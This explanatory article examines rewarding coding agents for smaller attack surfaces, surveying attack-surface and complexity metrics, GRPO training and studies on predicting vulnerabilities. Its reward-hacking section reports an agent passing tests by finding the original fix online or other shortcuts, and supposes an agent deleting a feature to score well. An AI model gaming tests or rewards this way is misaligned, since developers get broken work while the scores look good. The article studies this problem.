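# Rewarding coding agents for smaller attack surfaces

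## What is an attack surface, and how does a reward shape what a coding agent writes?

A program's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can send data into it, get data out of it or trigger actions in it. Security engineers have long advised programmers to keep that set small. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a task. Its developers shape how it writes code partly by rewarding some results over others during training. These rewards are mostly based on tests of whether the code works. Developers could in principle also reward a smaller attack surface, or use a cruder measure such as the complexity of the code or the size of the change.

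### Flaws, entry points and exposure

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something it shouldn't. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* from official documents, and most of these definitions describe a weakness that someone could exploit. Many bugs, such as a misaligned button, aren't vulnerabilities because an attacker can't use them.

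An entry point is a function, route, port or file through which outside data reaches a program. (A route is a web address that a service answers by running a piece of code; a port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts network connections.) OWASP's *CRV2 ReducingAttSurf*, a draft page from a web security foundation, gives login screens, forms and file upload screens as examples. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, also treat a function that reads a configuration file as an entry point, because an attacker who can write to the file can feed data to the program indirectly. They add exit points, which are functions that send data out, for example by writing to a log. NIST's *attack surface* entry covers both directions, referring to points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data.

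Suppose a web service stores people's files and has a route for exporting them. When a user requests file 1041, the code checks that the user has logged in but not that the file belongs to them, so anyone with an account can request file 1042 and read a stranger's file. The route is the entry point and the missing check is the vulnerability. Security engineers call this kind of flaw broken access control. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a paper on a system for detecting it, calls it one of the most prevalent web security risks and gives a similar example, in which code returns an invoice without checking whose it is. Such flaws are hard to detect with fixed rules because each application has different requirements for who may act on what, so a rule written for one program does not work for another.

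Adding the check would remove this flaw. The reason to expose less as well is that the code may contain flaws nobody has found yet. Michael Howard, drawing on his experience in Microsoft's security group, wrote in *Attack Surface* that all code has some chance of containing a vulnerability, and that even perfect code is perfect only by the standards of its day. For example, integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, had gone from almost unknown to a favourite attack within four years. Howard therefore told developers not to rely on code quality alone, but also to run less code by default, let fewer untrusted users reach the code that does run, and give that code fewer privileges so that a successful attack does less damage.

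In Microsoft's own products, default settings and privileges affected how serious a flaw was. An old encryption protocol called PCT contained a flaw, and the fix was critical for Windows 2000 web servers that used encryption, which had PCT switched on. Windows Server 2003 contained the same faulty code, but Microsoft had disabled PCT there, so attackers could not reach the code by default. Another flaw, in the web viewer of a reporting product called Crystal Reports, let attackers read and delete files, but they could only read them if the web process ran under a low-privilege account.

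The advice is still current. Meta (2026) lists minimising unnecessary attack surface as the first of three strategies for securing WhatsApp, alongside more checking of its remaining C and C++ code and a switch to safer languages for new code. Howard conceded that the advice has a limit, since a system that runs no code would be extremely secure but not very useful. New features tend to add entry points. When Manadhata and colleagues measured three successive versions of an SAP business service, the attack surface grew each time as SAP added features, even though the developers closed off one public interface in the last version.

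### From a task to a patch

A coding agent starts with a task, often a bug report, and a copy of the program's code in an isolated environment. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, describes a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as searching the code, editing a file or running a command, then receives the output and chooses again based on everything so far. When the model stops, it has usually changed some files. The lines added and deleted make up the patch, also called a diff.

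Given a report that users can export one another's files, an agent might write any of three patches. Patch A makes the export route compare the file's owner with the logged-in user before returning a file, and refuse if they differ. Patch B adds the same check along with a lot of extra code, installs a new library, and leaves in a debug route that the agent used to inspect files while it worked. Patch C deletes the export route.

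All three patches fix the vulnerability. Patch A leaves the attack surface about the same, since the route still exists but now behaves correctly. Patch B enlarges it by adding a debug route, which is a new entry point, and a library whose code the service's developers did not write and may never read. Patch C shrinks it but removes a feature that people use. Manadhata and colleagues wrote that a good patch should remove a vulnerability without increasing the attack surface. Patches A and C both meet that standard, even though C removes a useful feature, so the standard should also require that the program still do its job.

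In real repairs, models also get the access control wrong. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) examined 2,735 patches by language models, all of which applied cleanly and compiled where necessary. It sorted their failures along four dimensions of repair strategy. Depending on the dimension, 3% to 14% of the patches by Anthropic's agent Claude Code failed, as did 2% to 11% of those by OpenAI's Codex. Models working without an agent's tools often did worse.

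### Training on task tests

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a program scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For agents that fix bugs, the score comes mainly from running tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using tests as the primary reward wherever a project has them and adding other signals as support.

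Developers can build such tests in bulk from the history of open-source projects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a pipeline that takes a change from GitHub, the code-hosting site, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the program to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one, since otherwise they could not be used to distinguish a working solution from a failed one. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, a patch earns the full score only if it passes both the tests that exposed the bug and the older tests for behaviour that already worked.

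For the export route, a bug-exposing test would log in as one user, request another user's file and check that the request is refused. An older test would check that owners can export their own files. Patches A and B pass both tests. Patch C deletes the feature, which also blocks the request for another user's file, so it can pass the bug-exposing test but fails the older one. If nobody wrote that older test, Patch C can get the full reward.

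A common algorithm for training a model on scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO instead has the agent attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average score as the baseline. If an agent makes eight attempts at the export bug and three pass, the algorithm makes the steps in those three more likely, because they scored above the average, and the steps in the five failures less likely. The change is larger for attempts that score further from the average, relative to the spread of scores in the group.

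Now suppose that two of the three passing attempts produced Patch A and one produced Patch B. If the reward is one for a pass and zero for a failure, all three get the same score and are reinforced equally. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on training models to write concise tests, notes that standard GRPO also applies a single value to every token (a word or word fragment) in an attempt. So the lines that define the debug route are reinforced as much as the line that checks ownership. Kuaishou's team kept a critic for its own model partly because one score for a long attempt assigns credit so coarsely.

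If all eight attempts pass, the agent learns nothing from the group. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that when every attempt at a task has the same test result, none scores above the average, so the reward gives no training signal, however much the attempts differ in quality. A group with five copies of Patch A and three of Patch B would leave the agent's habits unchanged. Groups in which every attempt passes presumably become more common as agents improve.

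Wu and colleagues propose that the model compare its own attempts in pairs. The comparisons add a bonus or penalty small enough that a passing attempt always outscores a failing one. Their criteria for passing attempts include whether the fix was targeted and avoided unnecessary changes, which is close to the difference between Patch A and Patch B. In their main experiments, however, they compared only failed attempts, because this took fewer comparisons and performed about as well or better. They measured performance on benchmarks that count passing tests, so their results don't show whether comparing passing attempts would have made the patches cleaner.

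A reward based only on tests does not penalize unnecessary libraries or permissions, just as it does not penalize unnecessary routes. A patch that runs the service under an administrator's account can pass every test that a more cautious patch passes. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* that a new library can duplicate what a project already has while the tests still pass. They studied 117,062 changes that agents and humans proposed on GitHub to projects' dependencies, the outside libraries that a project relies on. Of the agents' changes, 45% added a dependency, though the researchers could not tell how many of those additions the tasks required. Among the dependencies that agents added or updated, 2.46% had a publicly known vulnerability at the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. The gap is suggestive at best because the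 two groups may have worked on different tasks.

Some developers already reward more than passing tests. Cursor's team scores its agent's code for correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. The team also stopped scaling by the spread of scores, as GRPO does, because this would greatly magnify small differences in behaviour when all the attempts in a group are equally correct. Kuaishou's report lists ten rule-based parts of its reward, including one for deleting temporary scripts, logs and other debugging files. None of the ten concerns routes, libraries or permissions, and the rule about debugging files might not catch a debug route in the service's own code.

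### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that every check on an agent's work is a proxy for human intent. A passing test is a proxy for working software, and a count of entry points, a complexity score or the size of a patch would be a proxy for secure software.

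Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, first formally defined it as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. They prove that, across all possible ways of behaving, including partly random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it gives every behaviour the same expected score. The theorem does not establish how much harm a particular proxy does in practice.

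The Qwen team's coding agent sometimes passed tests by finding the original fix online or taking other shortcuts. Across three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, an average of 28.57% of attempts both passed and used a shortcut that the team's monitor recognised. When the team penalised such behaviour during training, that share fell to 0.56%, and the share of attempts that passed without a recognised shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team used the same monitor to set the penalties and count the shortcuts, so any shortcut it could not recognise would be missing from these numbers.

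Patch B is not reward hacking under a test-only reward, because the debug route earns the agent nothing extra. The reward just does not discourage it. Patch C would be reward hacking if developers rewarded the agent for a smaller attack surface and no test covered exports, because the agent could then get the full reward by removing the feature it was supposed to repair.

No published experiment seems to have included a formal attack surface metric in a coding agent's reward. The closest evidence comes from rewards for small edits and for passing security checks. Whether the idea is worth trying depends on whether measures of attack surface, complexity and patch size predict real vulnerabilities, whether an agent can game them, and how often a preference for small changes leaves tasks unsolved or protective code unwritten.

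## How are attack surface and code complexity measured?

To reward a smaller attack surface, developers need a number that a program can compute for each patch. Michael Howard produced an early measure of attack surface at Microsoft by adding up the features of Windows that attackers tended to use. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University later replaced Howard's list of features with a definition meant to fit any program. Their metric requires a lot of human judgment, so a reward would probably rely at least partly on simpler counts, such as lines changed or libraries added.

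### Howard's quotient for Windows

Howard called the score the Relative Attack Surface Quotient. It began with 17 features that gave attackers likely openings, such as open network sockets, guest accounts and files that anyone could change. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) added three more, based on whether the web browser and mail program will run code embedded in pages and messages. To compute the quotient, an analyst counts the instances of each feature on a running system, multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results.

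The weights reflect how useful a feature is to an attacker. An open socket counts 1.0. A named pipe, which is a channel between programs, counts 0.8 because attackers generally can't reach it over the internet. An installed and enabled service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A service with both properties adds 2.1, about five times as much as one with neither.

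Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3. When Howard and colleagues followed Microsoft's security checklist, which involved disabling services and removing unnecessary accounts, the score fell to 395.4. Doing the same on Windows 2000 lowered its score from 342.2 to 305.1.

They warned against reading too much into the total because it adds unlike things. A system with many open sockets and few guest accounts could score the same as one with the reverse, although the two face different attacks. They preferred to compare one feature at a time, between versions or configurations of the same system, and thought ranking Windows against Linux this way would be a big mistake. They also imagined a dial on a programmer's screen showing whether the latest change had increased or decreased the attack surface. A reward for a coding agent would need a similar measurement after every patch.

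### The Manadhata-Wing metric

Manadhata and Wing first tried Howard's method on four versions of Linux. They found no systematic way to choose the features or the weights, so they took 14 features from public vulnerability bulletins and weighted them all equally (Manadhata and Wing, 2011, *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*). The method had worked for Windows because Howard knew Windows very well. Manadhata and Wing wanted a method that did not depend on such an expert or on a record of past attacks.

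In their metric, an attacker can use three kinds of resource to send data in or get it out: methods (the functions in the program's code), channels (such as sockets) and data items that outlast a single run (such as files, cookies and database records). The metric then takes three steps:

1. Identify the resources an attacker can use. These are the methods that act as entry or exit points, the channels through which outsiders can connect, and the lasting data items that an entry point reads or an exit point writes.
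2. Give each resource a ratio of damage potential to effort. Damage potential depends on a method's privilege, a channel's protocol or a data item's type. Effort depends on the access rights that an attacker must obtain before using the resource.
3. Add up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data items.

If *d* is damage potential and *e* is effort, the result is three sums:

(Σ *d*/*e* over methods, Σ *d*/*e* over channels, Σ *d*/*e* over data items)

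In an earlier paper, *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) derive this score from ordinary risk estimation, which multiplies the consequence of each possible event by its probability and adds the products. Here the probability would be the chance that a method contains an exploitable vulnerability. Since that chance is hard to estimate, they set it to one for every method. The score therefore measures how exposed a program is, regardless of how well its programmers wrote it.

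Patch A adds the missing ownership check to the export route, but it does not change the privilege the route runs with or the login it requires. The patch can therefore leave the score unchanged, and a reward based on this metric alone would then give the coding agent nothing for the repair.

The 2007 paper also proves that a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks. More precisely, if one program exposes everything another does plus at least one more resource, and the two are otherwise alike, the first program allows every potential attack that the second does and at least one more. For example, adding a debug route to Patch A makes it worse in this sense. However, the proof defines a potential attack as any sequence of actions in which data enters or leaves the program, including ordinary use, so the theorem comes close to restating the definition. The theorem also can't rank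 a patch that adds one route and removes a different one. Developers need the numerical scores for that, and those scores depend on the ratios they choose.

### A comparison of two FTP servers

*Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, by Manadhata, Wing and colleagues, applied the metric to two open-source file-transfer servers, ProFTPD 1.2.10 (28,000 lines of C code) and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 (26,000 lines).

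They began by marking where each server's code changes its privileges or checks a login. A tool then mapped which functions call which, and they picked out the functions that call standard C routines for reading or writing data. To find the channels and files, they ran both servers and watched what each opened.

For damage potential, they gave 5 to a function running as root (the Unix administrator account, which can do anything), 4 to one running under ProFTPD's special account, and 3 to one running as an ordinary authenticated user. For effort, they gave 5 to access that requires root, 3 to access that requires a login, and 1 to access open to anonymous or unauthenticated users. A function that runs as root and is reachable before login therefore scores 5/1 = 5, while one that runs as root but requires a login scores 5/3, or about 1.67.

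ProFTPD had 107 entry and exit points. Grouped by privilege and access rights, they give:

16 × 5/5 + 25 × 5/3 + 27 × 5/1 + 10 × 4/3 + 19 × 4/1 + 10 × 4/1 = 322.0

The published score is 312.99, which seems to be an arithmetic slip, since the paper's own counts and values give 322.0. The ranking is the same either way. The paper also prints 21.5 for ProFTPD's data score, which the 2007 paper corrects to 18.9. With both corrections, the results are:

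| Kind of resource | ProFTPD count | ProFTPD score | Wu-FTPD count | Wu-FTPD score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry and exit points | 107 | 322.0 | 119 | 392.3 |
| Channels | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Data items | 42 | 18.9 | 44 | 17.6 |

(The researchers counted each file twice, once for who can read it and once for who can write to it.)

Most of the gap in the first row comes from functions that run as root and are reachable without a login. Wu-FTPD has 39 such entry and exit points and ProFTPD has 27, a difference that accounts for 60 points of the 70-point gap in their scores. In the last row, ProFTPD has fewer data items but a higher score because more of them are open to every user. A plain count would have reversed the two servers' ranking on data, which is Manadhata and colleagues' main argument for using ratios.

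Neither server is better on everything. Manadhata and colleagues suggest that an administrator who worries about attackers gaining privileges should choose ProFTPD, and one who worries about the safety of stored files should choose Wu-FTPD. A reward has to be a single number, so for every program they train the agent on, developers would have to decide in advance how much an exposed function matters compared with an exposed file.

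### What the metric leaves to judgment

Manadhata and Wing concede that the exact values are subjective and that a tool can't assign them automatically. Small changes to them can reverse a result. In the FTP comparison, the effort values for files were 5 for root access, 4 for ProFTPD's account, 3 for an authenticated user and 1 for everyone. If an analyst lowered the value for an authenticated user from 3 to 2, the four levels would stay in the same order, but Wu-FTPD's data score would rise from 17.6 to 19.6. ProFTPD's would stay at 18.9, so ProFTPD would rank as the safer server on data.

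Some evidence supports the metric's choice of attributes. Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators, most of whom agreed that a method's privilege indicates damage potential and that its access rights indicate the effort an attack requires. The answers about channel protocols and data types were not statistically significant. In 110 Microsoft security bulletins, all six attributes were related to the severity of the vulnerability in the expected direction. These results don't establish what numeric values to assign, such as whether root should count as 5 or 50.

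Adding ratios can also give odd results when the ratios differ greatly. A program with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores worse than a program with one entry point and a ratio of 999, though Manadhata and Wing admit that the first is intuitively more secure. They recommend comparing only similar programs, where they don't expect such cases. Two patched versions of the same program should usually be similar enough to compare.

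Analysts also have to decide what counts as exposed. Formally, a function is an indirect entry point if it receives outside data from another function in the same program. The FTP researchers found no tool that could trace this, so they left out indirect entry and exit points, which means both servers' scores are underestimates. The count also depends on how programmers divide their code into functions. If Patch A put its ownership check in a new function that looks up the file's owner in a database, that function would count as a new entry point because it receives data from outside the program. Writing the same check inside the existing export function would not add an entry point.

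### Other definitions of attack surface

Other researchers mean different things by the term. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Definitions*, reviewed 644 works that used the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The rest included 48 different definitions. The reviewers sorted the ones that other works had cited into six themes:

- the methods, channels and data in a system, as in Manadhata and Wing's metric
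- all the ways an attacker could cause damage
- the flows of data and control through the program
- a list of features open to attack, such as ports and services
- the barriers that prevent attacks
- the vulnerabilities that users can reach

The choice of definition affects which patches look good. Patch A leaves the attack surface unchanged if the term means exposed methods or features, but shrinks it if the term means reachable vulnerabilities. Under this last definition, a program without vulnerabilities has no attack surface, however many routes into it there are. Theisen and colleagues treat the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing as standard but advise people to choose the definition that suits their field. Only 41 of the 644 works applied the idea to binaries, files or functions, roughly the level at which a coding agent's patch changes a program.

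In *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, Heumann, Keller and Türpe consider Manadhata and Wing's approach generic but perhaps slightly tailored to machines that offer network services. In a web application, some of the risk lies in the user's browser, for instance when an attacker gets a page to run a malicious script. They therefore proposed a metric with 22 components, most of which a tester can observe from the browser without the source code. An application gets 8 points if it accepts file uploads, 7 if it loads scripts from another site and 1 if it uses forms. They set the weights by estimating each component's importance. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared components, with a maximum of 60.79.

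Heumann and colleagues tried the metric on six sites and applications. A research group's website, made up mostly of static pages, scored 16.83, while two full document management systems each scored 16.98. The scores were so close because they depend mostly on whether an application has a feature, and much less on how much of it there is. This makes the metric a poor fit for judging patches. If the file-storage service already accepts data through web addresses and forms, Patch B's debug route might not change its score. Heumann and colleagues call the single score a "lossy compression" and recommend comparing the components as well.

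*Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (2025) proposes a fully automated metric based on the flaws reported by SonarQube, a widely used static analyser (a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it). The metric divides the damage potential of each kind of flaw by the effort needed to exploit it, estimating the effort from known vulnerabilities of the same kind. A deliberately flawed program of 250 lines scored as high as 0.04, while Apache IoTDB, a database with about 356,000 lines, scored 0.021. The metric keeps Manadhata and Wing's ratio but does not look for entry points, so a new debug route would add nothing to the score unless SonarQube found a flaw in it. A flaw in code no attacker can reach would still count in full.

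### Cheaper measures

Developers can also measure the size and complexity of code, which say nothing directly about exposure but may still predict vulnerabilities.

*Lines of code* is the simplest measure of a program's size. Only some tools count blank lines and comments. *Patch size* is the number of lines that a patch adds and deletes. Version control software usually records an edited line as one deletion and one addition, so an edit to three lines can count as six, or as three if a tool counts each edited line once.

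*Churn* is the amount of code added, changed or deleted over a period or in one change. For a single finished patch, churn equals patch size. Over a period, it also includes edits that are later undone. If an agent writes 50 lines and deletes them before it finishes, its churn is 100 lines and its patch size is zero. A related measure, *excess edit distance*, compares a patch with a known minimal fix.

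*Cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. An analyst can draw the function as a diagram of code blocks, with an arrow for each possible jump between them. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of blocks, plus two. Suppose the export function checks whether the user has logged in, then either refuses the request or sends the file, and then ends. That makes four blocks and four arrows, for a complexity of 2. Adding the ownership check gives five blocks and six arrows, for a complexity of 3. For most functions, counting the branches and adding one gives the same number faster.

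A security check makes code more complex by this measure, so any reward for lower complexity will slightly penalise the agent for each check it adds, unless it simplifies something else.

*Cognitive complexity* is meant to measure how hard code is for a person to follow. The company behind SonarQube introduced it partly because cyclomatic complexity treats all branches alike. Cognitive complexity adds one point for each branch or loop, plus one for every level of nesting around it. Three `if` statements in a row score 3, while three nested `if` statements score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Both arrangements have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. An ownership check would add one point at the top level of the export function, or two inside the login branch.

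A *new dependency* is an outside library that the program did not use before the patch. Most projects list their libraries in a file, so a script can compare the list before and after the patch. The list may understate the change because a new library often needs other libraries, sometimes dozens. Many projects also keep a lock file, which gives a fuller count because it records everything the installer fetched.

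A *new permission* lets a program do something it could not do before, such as read a phone's contacts or write to a company's cloud storage. Android apps and many cloud services declare their permissions in files, which a script can compare in the same way. Counting permissions can mislead here too, because one permission may grant access to everything in an account.

### What a reward can compute in seconds

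An algorithm such as GRPO needs a score for every attempt at every task, so individual patches must be scored automatically. Computing the score also shouldn't add much to the time it takes to run the task tests.

Patch size, both complexity scores, new libraries and declared permissions all meet this standard. A script only has to read the changed files before and after the patch, which should take seconds at most. To measure churn over a longer period, the script also needs the project's history.

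Entry points are harder to measure. Many web frameworks have programmers declare routes in a standard form, and a script can list these quickly. The script will miss any routes the program creates while running and any ports the program opens. To find those, the script has to start the program and inspect it, but a training environment often already runs the program for the task tests.

The full Manadhata-Wing score needs the most preparation. Manadhata and Wing note in a short summary, *An Attack Surface Metric*, that it requires source code and manual input. A coding agent already has the source code, but someone would still have to assign the values and mark where the program checks logins and changes privileges. They could perhaps do this once for each program and let software recompute the score for each patch, though a patch that moves a login check or adds a privilege level could make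 the markings out of date. The automatic steps can work on large business programs, since Manadhata and Wing built a tool that measures SAP's Java software.

Making the metric more automatic tends to change what it measures. Theisen, Herzig and colleagues observed in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) that earlier measurements had relied on either manual effort or alternative definitions. Their method estimates the attack surface from records of the code that was running when a program crashed. These records build up as people use the program, so they can't be used to score a patch that an agent has just written. The 2025 score based on SonarQube needs no manual work on each program, but it looks up vulnerability records online as it runs, which its developers call a major bottleneck. They suggest storing the records locally.

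### The three patches compared

The table below applies the quick measures to the three patches for the export route. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Patch A: adds the ownership check | Patch B: adds the check, extra code, a library and a debug route | Patch C: deletes the export route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch size | 3 changed lines | 40 lines | 25 deleted lines |
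| Change in entry points | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| New libraries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in cyclomatic complexity | +1 | +6 | −4 |

Patch B ranks last on every measure. Patch A ranks best on patch size, while Patch C ranks best on entry points and complexity, even though it removes a feature that people use.

The count of entry points also rises by 1 for Patch B's debug route, no matter how dangerous the route is. With the FTP study's values, a debug route in a service running as root would add 5 to the method score if anyone could reach it, but only 1.67 if it required a login.

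A scores better than C on patch size only because deleted lines count. If developers rewarded a smaller program instead of a smaller patch, C would score better because it removes 25 lines. Even when deletions count, in many web frameworks an agent can remove a route with a smaller patch than A by deleting only the line that registers it. An empty patch, which leaves the vulnerability in place, would beat A on patch size and complexity and tie with it on the other two measures.

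## Do complexity, size and churn predict vulnerabilities?

Large, complex and frequently changed files contain more known vulnerabilities, but the relationship is weak, and complexity seems to predict vulnerabilities mostly because complex files are longer. The relationship also comes from code that people had already written, so it does not show that rewarding a coding agent for better scores on these measures would make its code safer.

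Security experts blamed complexity for vulnerabilities long before anyone measured its effect. In lecture slides, software security researcher Laurie Williams quotes several of them (Williams, 2020), including Bruce Schneier, who called complexity "the worst enemy of security". The reasoning is that complex code is hard to understand and test, so more flaws survive in it.

### Files with known vulnerabilities

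Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, tested whether these measures predict vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. They computed 28 measures for each file: 14 of complexity (including lines of code), 3 of churn, and 11 of developer activity, such as how many people had changed the file. They counted a file as vulnerable if developers fixed a vulnerability in it after release. Firefox had 34 releases, each with more than 10,000 files, and the kernel had 13,568 files and 258 known vulnerabilities. Fewer than 1.4% of the files in either project were vulnerable.

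In both projects, at least 24 of the 28 measures differed between vulnerable and other files in the direction the researchers had expected. They trained a simple statistical model to identify vulnerable files using three measures at a time. For Firefox, they trained it on earlier releases and tested it on later ones. They had only one release of the kernel, so they repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the files and tested on the rest. When the measures could be drawn from all three kinds, the models identified over 80% of the vulnerable files while flagging under 25% of the others.

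Complexity did worst. The table gives the range of results across Firefox releases.

| Measures used | Vulnerable files caught | Other files flagged | Share of all code in flagged files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity only | 76–86% | 22–34% | 74–85% |
| Churn only, developer activity only, or all three kinds | 68–88% | 17–26% | 49–65% |

The researchers set a target of catching at least 70% of vulnerable files with at most 25% false alarms. On the kernel, the complexity models never met it in 100 test runs, while the churn models met it in more than half. Complexity may also matter more in some projects than in others. Shin and colleagues cite work on 14 PHP web applications in which the correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities varied a lot between projects.

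The best single measures described a file's history. The number of past changes to a file met the threshold in all 80 Firefox runs, and the number of developers who had worked on it was the only measure to do so in most of the kernel runs. These measures are no use for rewarding an agent, because they are the same for any two patches to the same file, such as patches A and B from the file-storage example.

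*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) found a similar pattern in Microsoft's Windows Vista, which had over 40 million lines of code and, at the time, 66 publicly reported vulnerabilities. The study correlated each measure with the number of vulnerabilities per binary (a compiled program or library file). A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation was 0.292, for how often engineers had edited the code. It was 0.281 for total lines of code, 0.276 for total cyclomatic complexity and 0.254 for total churn. All four are small by the usual convention.

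The Vista team's prediction models raised few false alarms but missed most of the vulnerable binaries. The best median precision (the share of flagged binaries that really are vulnerable) was 0.667, while the model that used every measure had a median recall (the share of vulnerable binaries that get flagged) of only about 0.2. Shin and colleagues got high recall and very low precision, partly because they removed most of the harmless files from their training data, which makes a model flag more files. The Vista team trained on the natural mix, in which vulnerable binaries were rare. The measures were more useful for ranking, which would help a security team decide where to look first. Among the ten binaries that each Vista model rated riskiest, 42% to 62% were vulnerable.

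### Changes that introduced vulnerabilities

A reward for a coding agent scores changes, and even a risky file can receive a safe change. In *When a Patch Goes Bad*, Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 commits (recorded changes) that contributed the faulty code over 17 years. These commits had more than twice as much churn on average as other commits, even after the researchers adjusted for lines of code. A commit was also twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability when its author was new to the code.

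Of the three field studies, this one gives the most support to a preference for small patches. But it is an exploratory study of one program, and an average can hide many small commits that did serious damage. Developers also tend to make large commits when they add features, and new code can be wrong however concisely it is written. An agent that split a feature into five small patches would have less churn per patch but add the same amount of new code.

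### What complexity adds once length is fixed

A 2,000-line file has more places for a flaw than a 200-line file, and it also has more branches. So complexity would correlate with vulnerabilities even if branching caused no vulnerabilities. Length is a confounder here, a third factor that produces a correlation between two others.

El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001), in *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics*, demonstrated a strong effect of this kind for ordinary bugs and questioned earlier findings that had ignored it. (A class is a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it.) According to *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026), most of the metrics they examined no longer predicted faults once they controlled for class size. The usual way to control for it is a partial correlation, which removes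 the part of a relationship that length can explain:

*r*(complexity, flaws | length) = (*r*<sub>cf</sub> − *r*<sub>cl</sub> × *r*<sub>lf</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>cl</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>lf</sub>²))

Here *r*<sub>cf</sub> is the correlation between complexity and flaws, *r*<sub>cl</sub> between complexity and length, and *r*<sub>lf</sub> between length and flaws. The Vista paper gives *r*<sub>cf</sub> as 0.276 and *r*<sub>lf</sub> as 0.281, but doesn't give *r*<sub>cl</sub>. If *r*<sub>cl</sub> were 0.9, the partial correlation would be (0.276 − 0.9 × 0.281) / √(0.19 × 0.921), or about 0.06. An engineer who already knew a Vista binary's length would then learn almost nothing more about its flaws from its complexity.

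The last column of the Firefox table shows the same problem in real data. The complexity models flagged at most about a third of the files, but those files held 74% to 85% of all the code, so the models mostly picked the longest files. To find the same number of vulnerabilities, a reviewer who followed them would have read from 7% fewer to 3% more lines than one who picked files at random. Churn and developer activity did better, reducing the lines to read by 16% to 42%.

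Simply ranking modules by lines of code predicted bugs as well as or better than most sophisticated models in a review of 72 studies, described in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*. The studies tried to predict bugs in one project from data on others.

Researchers disagree about whether to control for length. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder has to come before the thing it confounds, and a class's size does not come before its other properties. Adding a branch makes a function both longer and more complex, so controlling for length may also remove some of the real effect of complexity. Tahir and Xiao (2021) note that a 2014 study, like the one Evanco criticized, found a significant size effect for most object-oriented metrics and recommended always controlling for size. Either way, a complexity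 penalty in a reward is likely to work largely as a penalty on length.

### Rare vulnerabilities and false alarms

Suppose 1% of a project's 10,000 files are vulnerable, and a metric performs about as well as the Firefox models. It flags 80 of the 100 vulnerable files and 25% of the other 9,900, which is 2,475 files. Only 80 of the 2,555 flagged files, or about 3%, are vulnerable.

The metric is still informative. About 0.27% of the unflagged files are vulnerable, so a flagged file is roughly 12 times as likely to be vulnerable as an unflagged one. But nearly all the flags are false alarms because vulnerable files are rare. In Shin and colleagues' tests, precision was below 5% for every model in both projects. The model flagged 2,640 files in one Firefox release, and they estimated that one engineer inspecting a file a day would need more than seven years to get through them.

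New vulnerabilities in patches are at least as rare. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI agents' "silent" pull requests, which drew no discussion, and found that 98.53% of them left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. (That figure would include any pull request that fixed one flaw and introduced another.) In a study discussed below, researchers confirmed new vulnerabilities in a language model's patches for about 0.6% of bug reports.

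With a base rate of 0.6%, if a metric flagged 80% of vulnerable patches and 25% of the rest, about one in 50 flagged patches would be vulnerable. If developers penalized each flagged patch while training the agent with GRPO on groups of eight attempts, about two attempts in a typical group would lose reward, though usually none of the eight would contain a new vulnerability.

False alarms do less harm in training than in an inspection, since nobody has to spend a day on each one. A vulnerable patch would lose reward 80% of the time and a clean one 25% of the time, so training would still push the agent somewhat away from vulnerable patches. But the errors wouldn't cancel out over many attempts, as random errors tend to, because the metric flags clean patches for being long or complex, and some tasks require such patches. About 98% of the penalties would go to patches without a new vulnerability,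 and the agent would learn mainly from those penalties.

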